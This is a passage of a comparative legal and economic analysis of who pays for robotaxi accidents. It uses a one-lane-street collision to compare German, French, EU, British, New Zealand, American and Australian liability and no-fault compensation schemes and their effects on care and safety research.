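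Since a reform in 2002, keepers can no longer use the unavoidable-event defence against cyclists and pedestrians. Their only defence against people outside motor vehicles is force majeure. So if both vehicles had met the highest standard, the driver on the one-lane street would get nothing from the robotaxi's keeper, but the cyclist would still get $40,000.

Drivers are separately liable under section 18, which presumes they were at fault unless they can show otherwise. Someone who borrows a car isn't its keeper, so if they drove carefully, German courts don't reduce their own injury claim for the car's operating risk. If the driver had borrowed the car, the robotaxi's keeper might have to pay for the driver's injuries in full. Oddly, two people who drove in exactly the same way could recover different amounts because only one of them was the keeper of the car they drove.

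### Whether a software error defeats the defence

A keeper can't use the defence of an unavoidable event if the accident was due to a defect in the vehicle's condition or "a malfunction of its equipment". This wording covers more than mechanical parts, and driving software is as much a part of a robotaxi as its brakes. The defence fails even if the keeper couldn't have discovered the problem. If well-maintained brakes suddenly fail, the keeper can't call the crash unavoidable, and the same should be true if the software mistakes an oncoming car for a parked one.

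The one-lane street is a harder case, because the robotaxi's software made a sensible prediction that turned out to be wrong, and the wording of section 17 doesn't settle whether the exception covers that. The keeper could argue that nothing malfunctioned, just as nothing malfunctions in a human driver who guesses wrong. The other driver could reply that the exception is meant to leave technical risks with the person who runs the machine, and that a computer's wrong prediction is a technical risk.

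A court might not have to decide whether a misprediction counts as a malfunction. The robotaxi's keeper would first have to show that even the most careful driving wouldn't have prevented the collision, and an extremely careful driver would probably have waited until the other car's intentions were clear. With nobody at the wheel, the court would presumably have to apply that standard to the software. The human driver has the same difficulty. If neither side can prove the defence, the court divides the loss between them.

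### Germany and France compared

Under France's traffic accident law of 1985, often called the *loi Badinter*, the victim has to show only that a motor vehicle was involved in the accident. The driver or keeper can't avoid liability by pleading force majeure or by showing that a third person caused the accident. Cyclists, pedestrians and passengers recover for their injuries even if they were careless, unless their fault was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. Children under 16, people over 70 and severely disabled people lose their claim only if they deliberately sought the harm.

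Drivers have less protection, since their own fault can reduce or defeat their claim. But French courts don't reduce a claim merely because driving a car is dangerous, so a driver who wasn't at fault can recover the whole loss from the other side.

The one-lane street accident would then have these results, if each victim claims from the other people involved and the two vehicles in Germany pose equal risks:

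| Rule | Driver recovers (of $60,000) | Cyclist recovers (of $40,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence law | $0 | $0 |
| Germany, neither keeper proves an unavoidable event | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Germany, the robotaxi's keeper proves an unavoidable event | $0 | $40,000 |
| France | $60,000 | $40,000 |

Under the German equal split, each side bears $50,000, half of the total. The robotaxi's keeper owes the driver $30,000, and the two liability insurers can share the cyclist's $40,000 equally. That leaves the driver's side with $20,000 for the cyclist and $30,000 of the driver's own loss. If the court thought the robotaxi posed 60% of the operating risk, the driver would recover $36,000, and the cyclist would still recover $40,000.

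In France the insurers would also share the cyclist's loss equally when nobody was at fault, but the robotaxi's side would pay all of the driver's $60,000 loss. The robotaxi's side would pay $80,000 in total and the driver's side $20,000. The same rule applies to both vehicles, so if the robotaxi had also been damaged, its keeper could have claimed that loss from the driver's insurer.

The German rule seems easier to justify between two motorists. Each chose to put a dangerous machine on the road, so there is no obvious reason why one should bear the other's whole loss when both behaved well. The French rule makes each pay for the other's loss, so the one with the more expensive damage receives more than they pay. Both rules would treat a driver with a private self-driving car the same as the robotaxi company, even though the company can spread its losses across many fares.

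American victims mostly lack such a claim. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that the United States has no federal liability statute for self-driving cars, so victims rely on state negligence and product liability law. It adds that the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, wouldn't create liability rules either.

Utah's new statute is a partial exception. It allows a claim without proof of fault, much like keeper liability, but caps recovery at $100,000. A cyclist with a $40,000 injury would apparently recover the full amount, but one with a million-dollar injury would still bear most of the loss.

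### The new European rules on defective products

A victim in Germany or France can also sue the producer of the driving system. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives 9 December, but according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), that date was an error in the directive's original text, which the EU has since corrected. A robotaxi put into service earlier generally stays under the old rules.

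The directive treats software as a product even when it is supplied on its own. In *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Januschewsky, an Austrian developer who builds apps with an AI coding tool, compares app sellers' new position to a kettle manufacturer's. British product liability law probably still excludes software supplied on its own, as Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains.

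Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Among other things, the court considers the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after its sale. Producers also remain responsible for defects that arise later while they control the product. The law firm Covington (2025) gives the example of failing to provide software or security updates. A robotaxi company that controls its vehicles' software throughout their working lives will have this responsibility for that whole period.

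The directive also extends compensation to psychological harm, lost or corrupted data, and the first €500 of property damage, which claimants previously had to bear themselves. Compensation for pain and suffering still depends on national law, so the cyclist's award could vary by country.

### Proving a defect

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier.

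A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence. Courts must also be able to require the producer to present that evidence in an accessible and understandable way, where appropriate and proportionate. A producer that hands over raw sensor data may therefore have to explain it. Denmark's draft implementing law would let courts order a company to create new documents from existing information, while Finland's would limit orders to how a company presents evidence it already has, and would exclude fines for refusing.

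The court can also *presume* a defect, that is, treat it as proved unless the producer shows otherwise. It does so if the producer fails to disclose evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, or if an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court can presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.

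A further presumption helps claimants when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. They then need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts word this threshold less strictly, which might make the presumption easier to obtain there. It isn't clear that the directive allows this, because it generally prohibits countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own.

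These provisions could greatly help a victim who can't prove fault. Suppose careless testing did cause the robotaxi's software to mistake the oncoming car for a parked one. The cyclist could point out that the robotaxi drove towards a plainly visible car and ask for the logs. If the company withheld them, the court would presume a defect. If it produced logs that even experts couldn't interpret, the cyclist could argue that a defect was likely and leave the company to disprove it.

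### A careful robotaxi with no defect

The same provisions don't help the injured person when the software worked as it should. On the one-lane street, the company would disclose a log of sensible driving. The collision alone isn't an obvious malfunction, since cars that work properly collide every day. The cyclist could ask for the presumption for technical complexity, but would have to show that a defect was likely, and the log is evidence against one. Even if the court granted the presumption, the company could use the log to rebut it.

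The cyclist's best argument is that people are entitled to expect a driverless car to get through a standoff on a narrow street without hitting anyone, since such standoffs are common. If a court agreed, it could find the software defective even though it worked as its designers intended. Courts have some freedom to decide this because no fixed formula determines how much safety people may expect.

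But people aren't entitled to expect a car that never has accidents, and a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. The company could therefore later release an update that waits two seconds longer without admitting that the earlier version was defective. The cyclist would have to show why the shorter wait was unsafe when the vehicle was on the street, and the parties would soon be back to arguing about whether another design would have been better overall.

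Producers also have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Germany is keeping this defence, while Finland continues to exclude it. That difference might decide a case about a strange failure inside a neural network, but it doesn't affect the one-lane street example, because the product there had no defect.

So if the driver and the cyclist had only their product claims, they would recover nothing, as under negligence. In Germany the cyclist would have little reason to bring such a claim, because the keeper owes the full amount. The driver has more reason to look for a defect, since the keeper may owe the driver only half. A defect might also let the keeper's insurer recover what it has paid. Without a defect, the loss stays with the keeper unless the law makes manufacturers liable for it, as some scholars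 propose.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who claim that someone's carelessness with an AI system harmed them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

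Because of the withdrawal, victims with no product claim, such as someone harmed by the careless use of a system that has no defect, must rely on each country's ordinary rules of proof. The withdrawal makes no difference to the cyclist, because the proposed presumption would have linked a defendant's fault to the harm and would not have applied without fault.

### Which countries have adopted the product rules

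An EU directive creates obligations for private companies only through national law. The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to write this one into theirs. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by August. Another twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps but hadn't published a draft, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no publicly known progress.

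Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled the final vote on its new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the law passed that week. Austria is likely to miss the deadline. Its consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, and as of 4 December the government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky.

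Until Austria passes its law, a victim there can't sue a software company under the directive itself. Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The victim might also claim compensation from the Austrian state for the delay, but that would require a second lawsuit. Someone injured by a defective robotaxi in Salzburg could therefore have a harder time making a product claim than someone injured a few kilometres away in Bavaria.

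## No-fault and insurer-pays-first schemes

Some countries have schemes that pay accident victims first, so the victims don't have to bring a difficult product claim. A *no-fault scheme* is a fund or insurance that compensates injured people regardless of who was to blame. Britain has a similar scheme for self-driving vehicles, in which the vehicle's insurer pays the victim and may then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

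### Britain's 2018 Act

Under section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer is liable for damage from an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself on a public road in Great Britain. If the vehicle is uninsured, its owner usually has to pay. A car using driver assistance doesn't count as driving itself.

Anyone who suffers damage can claim, including the person in charge of the vehicle. Goudkamp contrasts this with ordinary motor insurance, where the driver is the one person who can't benefit from the liability cover. The insurer pays for death, injury and up to £1.2 million of property damage. It doesn't pay for damage to the automated vehicle itself or for purely financial losses. Victims may still sue anyone else who was responsible, but they have little reason to.

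Careless victims, such as a cyclist riding without lights, receive less compensation, as under comparative fault. But that rule compares the victim's fault with the defendant's, and here the defendant is an insurer that did nothing wrong. The Act deals with this through provisions that Goudkamp calls "nothing short of an embarrassment". They treat the vehicle's behaviour as the insurer's fault and require the court to work out what reduction would apply if the victim had sued someone else.

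Rules that reduce damages for the victim's own carelessness work worst when the robotaxi drove well. If the court imagines a human who drove exactly as the robotaxi did, the cyclist's claim against that human would fail, so there would be no damages to reduce. A court might also put nearly all the blame on a slightly careless cyclist because the robotaxi made no mistake. Goudkamp's alternative is to look only at how far the victim fell short of reasonable care.

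### What "caused" means

Because the cyclist on the one-lane street was careful, the claim depends on whether a robotaxi that drove properly can have "caused" the accident. The Act doesn't define the word, and the law firm Burness Paull (2018) noted that this leaves its meaning to the courts.

Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, expects courts to ask whether the accident would have happened but for the automated vehicle. On that reading, victims recover even if the vehicle drove with due care. Goudkamp also considers the liability strict. The Act's wording supports both views, because section 2 doesn't mention fault and the Act expressly includes accidents that an automated vehicle only partly caused.

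McCormick (2022), however, says in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* that it is unclear how far the word implies fault. In McCormick's example, an automated vehicle stops unexpectedly, and a third car runs into the car behind it. Under a simple but-for test, the automated vehicle's insurer might have to pay for a collision between two other cars, even if the vehicle had a good reason to stop. A judge who found that result absurd might hold that a vehicle causes an accident only if something was wrong with its driving, in which case the cyclist would get nothing.

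A judge could avoid the absurd result without bringing in fault by requiring that the vehicle's own movements played a substantial part in the collision. The robotaxi on the one-lane street would satisfy that test because it drove into the gap. A robotaxi that stayed where it was might not, even if its pause misled the other driver into moving forward and hitting the cyclist. Under the but-for test, the insurer would probably have to pay in both cases.

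The broad reading seems more likely to prevail. If victims had to show that the vehicle drove badly, they would need the logs and experts that the Act was meant to spare them. The best counterargument is that Parliament may not have intended to be so generous. Goudkamp and Morgan both think legislators failed to notice that they were treating these victims better than people hit by human drivers. But judges interpret the words Parliament enacted, and such an oversight is a weak reason to add a fault requirement.

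Most insurers told the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart that they wanted guidance on these issues, according to McCormick. The Commissions nevertheless provisionally proposed leaving the causation provisions unchanged until there was practical experience (quoted in IFoA 2021, the response from the actuaries' professional body). The Commissions' final report in 2022 called the insurer's liability "good enough for now", according to Mondaq. The first person harmed by a robotaxi that was driving well may therefore have to pay for a test case.

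On the broad reading, the robotaxi's insurer would owe the whole loss, $40,000 to the cyclist and $60,000 to the driver, although the driver's decision to move forward was as much a cause as the robotaxi's. If the robotaxi was damaged, its keeper could recover that loss from the driver only by proving that the driver was careless. In Germany, each side would usually bear half of the $100,000.

Morgan objects that this breaches "tech-impartiality", the principle that tort law shouldn't encourage or discourage a technology that is as risky as the one it replaces. If both drivers had been human, neither would have owed anything. A stranger who develops a psychiatric illness after watching a robotaxi kill someone can apparently claim too, but usually couldn't if a human had been driving. Morgan suggests considering strict liability for human drivers as well, which would bring Britain closer to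 France.

### Who pays in the end, and what the 2024 Act changes

Once the insurer has settled with the victim, section 5 of the 2018 Act lets it recover from anyone else who was liable to the victim. In the one-lane street example, nobody else was liable, so the insurer pays the $100,000 and passes the cost on to the robotaxi company in premiums.

Even when the software was defective, the insurer may not get its money back. Morgan points out that the Act gives insurers no new grounds for suing. They face the same obstacles as a victim, including doubt about whether an over-the-air software update counts as a product. But unlike a victim, they can spot a pattern across many crashes, afford experts and choose a strong test case. Goudkamp suspects that they will mostly pursue careless human drivers, because British insurers cover those drivers. If so, British premium payers will often pay for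 mistakes by foreign software companies.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves this arrangement in place. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* confirms that insurers' liability to other road users still comes from the 2018 Act. The 2024 Act changes which vehicles qualify, replacing the government list used under the 2018 Act with a formal authorisation process.

Ministers are bringing the 2024 Act into force in stages. Wider offences of tampering with vehicles and their software took effect on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*). Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Restrictions on marketing a vehicle as self-driving start on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates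 to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*). Many other provisions were still not in force in early 2026, when the government was asking for evidence on how to implement them (JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*).

A passenger permit is not the same as listing or authorisation. If a robotaxi had only a permit, the insurer could argue that the 2018 Act didn't apply, and the cyclist would have to prove negligence or a defect. Victims of uninsured or untraced automated vehicles may also struggle to get compensation. When Goudkamp and Morgan wrote, the industry fund that compensates victims of uninsured drivers had not yet agreed to cover such vehicles.

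### New Zealand

New Zealand has had a much broader scheme since 1974. Under the Accident Compensation Act 2001, the public Accident Compensation Corporation covers nearly all injuries from accidents, on the road or elsewhere. The injury triggers payment, so nobody needs to decide whether the robotaxi caused the collision or drove well.

The corporation pays for treatment and rehabilitation, replaces up to 80% of lost earnings, subject to a maximum, and pays a lump sum for serious permanent impairment. In return, injured people can't sue for compensation, though they can still seek punitive damages. The scheme doesn't cover damage to cars, which is still handled through negligence law and private insurance.

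The money for road injuries comes mainly from levies on petrol and vehicle licences. Those levies would pay for the injuries on the one-lane street, and generally also for those caused by a developer's careless testing.

### American no-fault insurance and its thresholds

Twelve American states have a limited form of no-fault motor insurance. Injured people claim first from their own insurer, though pedestrians and cyclists often claim first from the insurer of a vehicle involved. The policy pays medical bills and some lost earnings up to a limit, but nothing for pain and suffering or damage to vehicles. Drivers fund the scheme through their premiums.

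Victims can sue only if their loss passes a threshold. Some states set a monetary threshold, such as a minimum amount of medical expenses, while others require a serious injury. New York, for instance, counts any fracture as serious. A monetary threshold gives claimants whose bills are just below it a reason to see the doctor again.

Passing the threshold doesn't help a victim when no one was at fault, because it only restores the right to sue for negligence. If the cyclist's policy limit was $10,000, the insurer would pay that much of the $40,000 loss and the cyclist would bear the rest. American no-fault insurance therefore covers the smaller residual losses and leaves much of the larger ones with the victim.

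### Australia and the subsidy objection

Every Australian state and territory has compulsory insurance for road injuries, and vehicle owners pay much of its cost through premiums. Some schemes pay regardless of fault, and others require fault for some or all benefits. The National Transport Commission, a government advisory body, warned in *Motor accident injury insurance and automated vehicles* (2019) that people injured by automated vehicles might get nothing from the fault-based schemes, because software can't be negligent.

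The Commission considered six options:

- change nothing
- exclude injuries caused by automated driving systems from the existing schemes
- expand the existing schemes to cover them
- create a separate scheme for automated vehicles
- set national minimum benchmarks
- let a single insurer cover all of a vehicle's liabilities

Nearly everyone the Commission consulted preferred to expand the existing schemes, and transport ministers agreed to that approach in August 2019. Victims would use the same process whether a person or an automated system was driving.

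The ministers also agreed that nobody should be "better or worse off" because they were hit by an automated vehicle instead of a human-driven one. This principle avoids the unequal treatment that Morgan criticises in Britain. But in a state that requires fault, the cyclist would receive no compensation under it, because a careful human driver would have owed nothing.

Many of those consulted objected that vehicle owners would end up subsidising technology companies. If faulty software injures someone, the scheme pays and then has to prove the fault to recover the money. The Insurance Commission of Western Australia told the National Transport Commission that it recovered less than 1% of its costs from liable parties. The car industry replied that the public will benefit greatly from automated vehicles, so it is reasonable for the public to bear some of the cost. That benefit may justify some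 support for the technology, but it hardly justifies a subsidy that grows with the number of people a company's software injures.

One proposed solution was a *reinsurance pool*, into which companies likely to be responsible for faults would pay in advance. Critics said it would be complex and would make careful companies pay for careless ones, although the Law Council of Australia thought risk-based contributions would deal with the second problem. Stronger rights of recovery had more support, and ministers made a review of those rights a condition of expanding the schemes. *Complexity abounds for AV liability* (Majstorovic, 2023) mentions giving insurers an automatic right to recover from the company responsible for the driving system.

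An automatic right of recovery would make the most difference in accidents where nobody was at fault. Under an ordinary right of recovery, the insurer has nobody to pursue after such an accident, so the cost stays with vehicle owners. This need not be a subsidy if each automated vehicle's premium reflects the injuries it is involved in, but insurers can't yet calculate that premium reliably because so few of these vehicles are on the road.

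### Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) proposes a federal scheme, *Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility*, that would charge manufacturers directly. A fund would pay for injuries "arising out of the operation" of a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle, even if the vehicle had no defect. The scheme is modeled on workers' compensation, under which American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault and employees give up the right to sue.

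The scheme would start only when such vehicles made up 25% of all vehicles registered in the United States. Abraham and Rabin think existing law is adequate until then. One forecast they cite puts the share at 40–60% in the 2050s, so the scheme might not start for another two decades.

Each victim could receive:

| Loss | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Medical expenses | Unlimited, minus small patient charges |
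| Lost wages | $1 million |
| Pain and suffering from lasting injuries | $500,000 |
| Death (paid to heirs) | $1 million |

Buyers could pay extra for higher limits. The scheme wouldn't cover property damage, which Abraham and Rabin would leave to ordinary property insurance.

Manufacturers would at first contribute to the fund according to their market share. Once there was enough data, each would pay according to the number and size of claims involving its own vehicles. Victims would submit claims through the vehicle owner's motor insurer, and the fund would decide whether to pay.

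In exchange, victims would lose the right to sue manufacturers and parts makers, even over ordinary defects such as failed brakes, so that the parties wouldn't have to argue about whether the brakes or the driving software caused the crash. Victims could still seek punitive damages for egregious conduct, and could sue outsiders such as a hacker or someone who dropped an object from a bridge. The fund wouldn't pay for injuries that owners caused by modifying their vehicles or neglecting maintenance.

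Fault would still matter in some cases under the scheme. Abraham and Rabin say that if a pedestrian stepped directly in front of an automated vehicle, the injury wouldn't arise from the vehicle's operation. They expect such cases to be rare. But the fund might use that example to refuse a claim by the nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, which would lead to the kind of argument about fault that the scheme is meant to avoid.

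Crashes with ordinary cars are the least settled part of the proposal. Abraham and Rabin describe three options for people injured in the ordinary car but don't choose firmly between them. These people could keep their present right to sue, claim from the manufacturers' fund, or rely on their own compulsory insurance. Letting them claim from the fund would put the cost on the companies best able to prevent such crashes, but would also make those companies pay for drunk and distracted human drivers. Abraham and Rabin suggest excluding the worst of these drivers. They answer the complaint that people in ordinary cars would pay nothing into the fund by noting that pedestrians wouldn't either.

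That is a large gap. If 25% of vehicles were automated, and they drove as far and were as likely to crash as the others, about 6% of two-vehicle crashes would involve two automated vehicles and about 38% would involve only one. The collision on the one-lane street is the second kind. The cyclist would have a claim on the fund, but the driver's position would depend on which option Congress chose.

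### A fund modelled on vaccine injuries

*Compensation at the Crossroads*, a 2019 proposal, would create a compensation fund for fully autonomous vehicles and keep lawsuits as an alternative. It borrows from America's National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which is funded by a tax on vaccines. The buyer and seller of each vehicle would split a tax on the sale equally, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would run the fund.

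Victims would have to apply to the fund first. They could then accept its offer and give up their right to sue the vehicle's manufacturer, designer and programmer, or reject it and go to court. Either way, they could still sue a careless human driver. The fund would cover injuries and deaths but not property damage, and might cap payments for pain and suffering, which the vaccine programme caps at $250,000.

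The proposal estimates payouts at about $2 billion a year. A tax of $270 on each autonomous vehicle would cover this if Americans bought 7.4 million a year. If they bought 2.5 million, the tax would have to be $800. The proposal uses the 2.5 million figure for 2020, when hardly any autonomous vehicles were on the road.

A sales tax also suits privately owned cars better than robotaxis, which drive much further each year. At $1,000 per vehicle, a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis would contribute $3 million once, no matter how many years it operated. That would cover 75 injuries like the cyclist's. A charge per mile would match the risk more closely.

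Nor does the fund escape the British argument about causation, since it would pay only for injuries "caused by" fully autonomous vehicles. The injuries on the one-lane street would have these results under the various schemes:

| Scheme | What the driver and cyclist get for their injuries | Who bears that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, broad reading of "caused" | Full compensation | Robotaxi's insurer, through the fleet's premiums |
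| New Zealand | Treatment and most lost earnings | Vehicle owners and petrol buyers |
| American no-fault state | Benefits up to the policy limit | Motor insurers up to the limit, then the victims |
| Australia, where the scheme requires fault | Nothing | The victims |
| Australia, where it doesn't | The scheme's benefits | Mostly vehicle owners |
| Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility | Capped benefits for the cyclist, and perhaps for the driver | Manufacturers, through vehicle prices |
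| 2019 fund, broad reading of "caused" | The fund's award | Buyers and sellers of autonomous vehicles |

### Cost and smaller awards

Paying more victims should cost more, and the American experience supports this. No-fault motor insurance failed to lower premiums in the 1970s and 1980s. According to research by Nora Freeman Engstrom that Abraham and Rabin cite, one main reason was that motor insurers ended up paying medical bills before health insurers did. Abraham and Rabin's own scheme would also pay before health insurers, because they want manufacturers to face the full cost of injuries. They hope that small charges to patients will control medical spending.

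On the other hand, no-fault schemes spend much less on lawyers. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1986 RAND study in which victims of motor accidents received 52% of the money spent on their lawsuits. Another, from 1991, estimated that a pure no-fault system would spend only about 7% on transaction costs, which would leave about 93% for victims. The figures are old, and the twelve states don't have pure systems, since they still allow lawsuits above the threshold. But the difference is large enough to compensate many victims who now get nothing.

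Victims who could have proved fault may receive much less than they would from a lawsuit. In *Benavides*, Tesla's share of Dillon Angulo's compensation was $23.1 million. Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility would not have applied to a driver assistance system, but if it had, he would have received his medical expenses and at most $1.5 million more, unless he also won punitive damages. Abraham and Rabin reply that most victims would be fully compensated, and quickly. For the cyclist, who would lose in court, any payment is an improvement. The optional lawsuit in the 2019 proposal protects people like Angulo better, but manufacturers would still face the largest claims.

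### Deterrence and the boundaries between schemes

Critics also worry that manufacturers who can't be sued will take less care. This is a serious problem for a flat tax, which costs a company the same however many people its vehicles injure. Abraham and Rabin would base each manufacturer's payments on its own claims. The 2019 proposal would instead protect manufacturers from lawsuits only if they share safety data with NHTSA and fix the problems the agency identifies. Manufacturers that disliked those conditions could leave the fund, but they would then face ordinary lawsuits.

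Any scheme limited to automated vehicles also creates disputes about which accidents it covers. Britain has reduced these by requiring one policy to cover both the vehicle and its human driver, so that two insurers can't each blame the other. But the insurer may still argue that the human was driving, particularly during a handover, because it would then owe nothing unless the human was careless. Under Abraham and Rabin's proposed rule, a bystander hurt by two automated vehicles chooses which one to claim against, and its manufacturer can't ask the other manufacturer to contribute.

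Experience with no-fault schemes suggests that some disputes will remain. Engstrom's study of the vaccine programme describes how claims handling became more adversarial in several of these schemes. Abraham and Rabin expect fewer disputes in their own scheme because officials would seldom need to use discretion, but every exception for a reckless driver or a wandering pedestrian would require some discretion.

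If a scheme covers all road injuries on the same terms, nobody has to establish who or what was driving. New Zealand's scheme covers accidents whether or not a vehicle was involved, and a vehicle's involvement affects only which levy funds the claim. However, the scheme excludes most illnesses. Someone who can't work after a collision gets up to 80% of their lost earnings, while someone equally disabled by a stroke usually has to rely on ordinary welfare benefits.

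## How each rule changes the care that drivers and manufacturers take

Liability rules decide who pays after a collision, but they also affect how many collisions happen, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Economists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with variations on one simple model.

### Care on both sides

In the model, two parties can each make an accident less likely by taking care. One spends x on care and the other spends y, counting time and effort as well as money. The chance of an accident, p(x,y), falls as either of them spends more, and an accident causes a loss of L. Society does best when this total is as small as possible:

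x + y + p(x,y)L

The last term is the expected loss. Extra care eventually costs more than it saves, so even the best outcome usually includes some accidents.

Suppose a robotaxi company and a cyclist use the same streets for a year. A collision would cost the cyclist $100,000, and taking care costs each side $300.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of a collision | Expected loss | Total |
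|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 3% | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| One of them | $300 | 1.8% | $1,800 | $2,100 |
| Both | $600 | 1% | $1,000 | $1,600 |

Negligence law can get both the company and the cyclist to take care. If the cyclist is careful, the company can either spend $300 on care and owe nothing, or save the $300 and expect to pay $1,800 in damages. The cyclist knows that a careful company won't owe anything, so riding carefully has an expected cost of $1,300 (the $300 plus the remaining $1,000 of expected loss), compared with $1,800 for riding carelessly. Strict liability also works if careless victims lose their compensation. If they keep it, the cyclist has no financial reason to spend the $300, though few people would ride carelessly just because someone else would pay for their injuries.

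Under either rule, $1,000 of expected loss remains when both sides are careful. Whoever bears it also has a reason to take precautions that courts don't check. For example, a court will examine how a robotaxi drove but hardly ever whether the trip was worth making. If running 10% more trips would earn the company another $60 a year but add $100 to the cyclist's expected loss, the company would run them under negligence, because a careful company pays no damages, but not under strict liability, because it would have to pay for the added loss.

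Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proved a general version of this in 1980. Guerra, Parisi and Pi explain in *Liability for robots II* (2021) that a party who doesn't bear the residual loss wants only to show due care, while the party who bears it wants to avoid the harm itself. No ordinary rule can put the whole loss on both parties at once, so Shavell called the choice between negligence and strict liability one "between the lesser of two evils" (quoted in Wagner, *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*).

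### Who pays for research that would halve the risk

Suppose research costing $300 a year would halve the remaining 1% risk. It would reduce the expected loss by $500, so society would gain $200.

Under negligence, the company owes nothing because it is already careful, so the research would cost it $300 and save it nothing. The cyclist would gain the $500 but can't rewrite a robotaxi's software, and thousands of cyclists can't easily join together to pay for the research. The company might do the research anyway to protect its reputation or satisfy a regulator. Product liability gives the same result when the robotaxi has no defect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems generally, arguing that if several parties could each reduce the harm, any party that wouldn't bear any of the loss will tend to invest too little.

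Strict liability makes the research worthwhile for the company, which spends $300 to avoid $500 in damages. If the keeper is liable and another company writes the software, the keeper should be willing to pay up to $500 a year more for the safer version. But the keeper would have to know it was safer, which is difficult when new software has hardly any crash record.

Under a no-fault scheme, the manufacturer's incentive to do the research depends on who funds the scheme. A petrol levy gives it no incentive. If manufacturers contribute by market share, one with a fifth of the market gets back only $100 of the $500 saving. If each pays for its own claims, as Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility would eventually require, the manufacturer saves the full $500. Caps on benefits can remove that incentive. If the scheme paid only half of what victims lost, the manufacturer would save $250, which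 is less than the $300 the research costs.

### Treating the missing research as negligence

A court could instead decide that a careful company would have done the research. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a well-known American case, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though radios weren't yet standard equipment. Guerra and colleagues cite the case as authority for a duty to keep technology up to date.

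But radios already existed in 1932, and the judges could find out what one cost and what it did. To judge research that nobody has done, a court would need to know what it would have cost, how likely it was to succeed, how many accidents it would have prevented and whether the results would have arrived before the crash. Small disagreements could decide the case. If the company's expert put the cost at $600 instead of $300, the research would cost more than the $500 it would save, and skipping it would be reasonable.

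*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) gives examples of what a court would have to decide, such as whether sensors should detect black ice and how thoroughly a manufacturer should test a modified material. Shavell expects courts to set some standards too high and others too low, and to overlook some precautions. Even with a good standard, a court might be unable to tell whether the manufacturer had met it. Guerra and colleagues would leave such decisions to manufacturers, who know the costs. They report that the scholar Eric Talley is more hopeful that negligence rules could work if the law revised its idea of fault.

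The cyclist also has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, which requires a chance of more than 50%. Research that halves the risk would have prevented half of the collisions, so the chance that it would have prevented this one is 50%. Without evidence from the logs that the research would have prevented this collision, the cyclist would lose even if the court agreed that the company should have done it.

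### Manufacturer residual liability

Guerra and colleagues would put the residual loss directly on the manufacturer. Their rule, *manufacturer residual liability*, applies to robots that a human operator has some control over, even if the operator only maintains the robot and responds to its warnings. A court would first ask whether the operator or the victim was careless. If only one of them was, that person bears the loss. If both were, the court applies the country's existing rule for shared fault, such as comparative fault. If neither was, the manufacturer compensates the victim, whether or not the robot had a defect.

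Operators and victims therefore still take care, because anyone who is the only careless party bears the whole loss. The manufacturer can then expect to pay for the accidents that remain. In Guerra and colleagues' model, doubling the spending on research halves the expected cost of accidents. Suppose $500 of research leaves $2,000 of expected accident costs:

| Research | Expected accident costs | Manufacturer's total |
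|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |

The manufacturer does best by spending $1,000 on research. Since it pays for the accidents as well as the research, that is also the best amount for society.

If manufacturers compete, their prices will include their expected liability. A dangerous robot will then cost more than a safe one, and buyers will tend to choose the safe one even if they can't judge safety themselves. But careful operators don't pay for accidents, so they may use their robots too much. The manufacturer can correct this by charging for use. If each mile adds two cents to its expected liability, it can charge two cents a mile.

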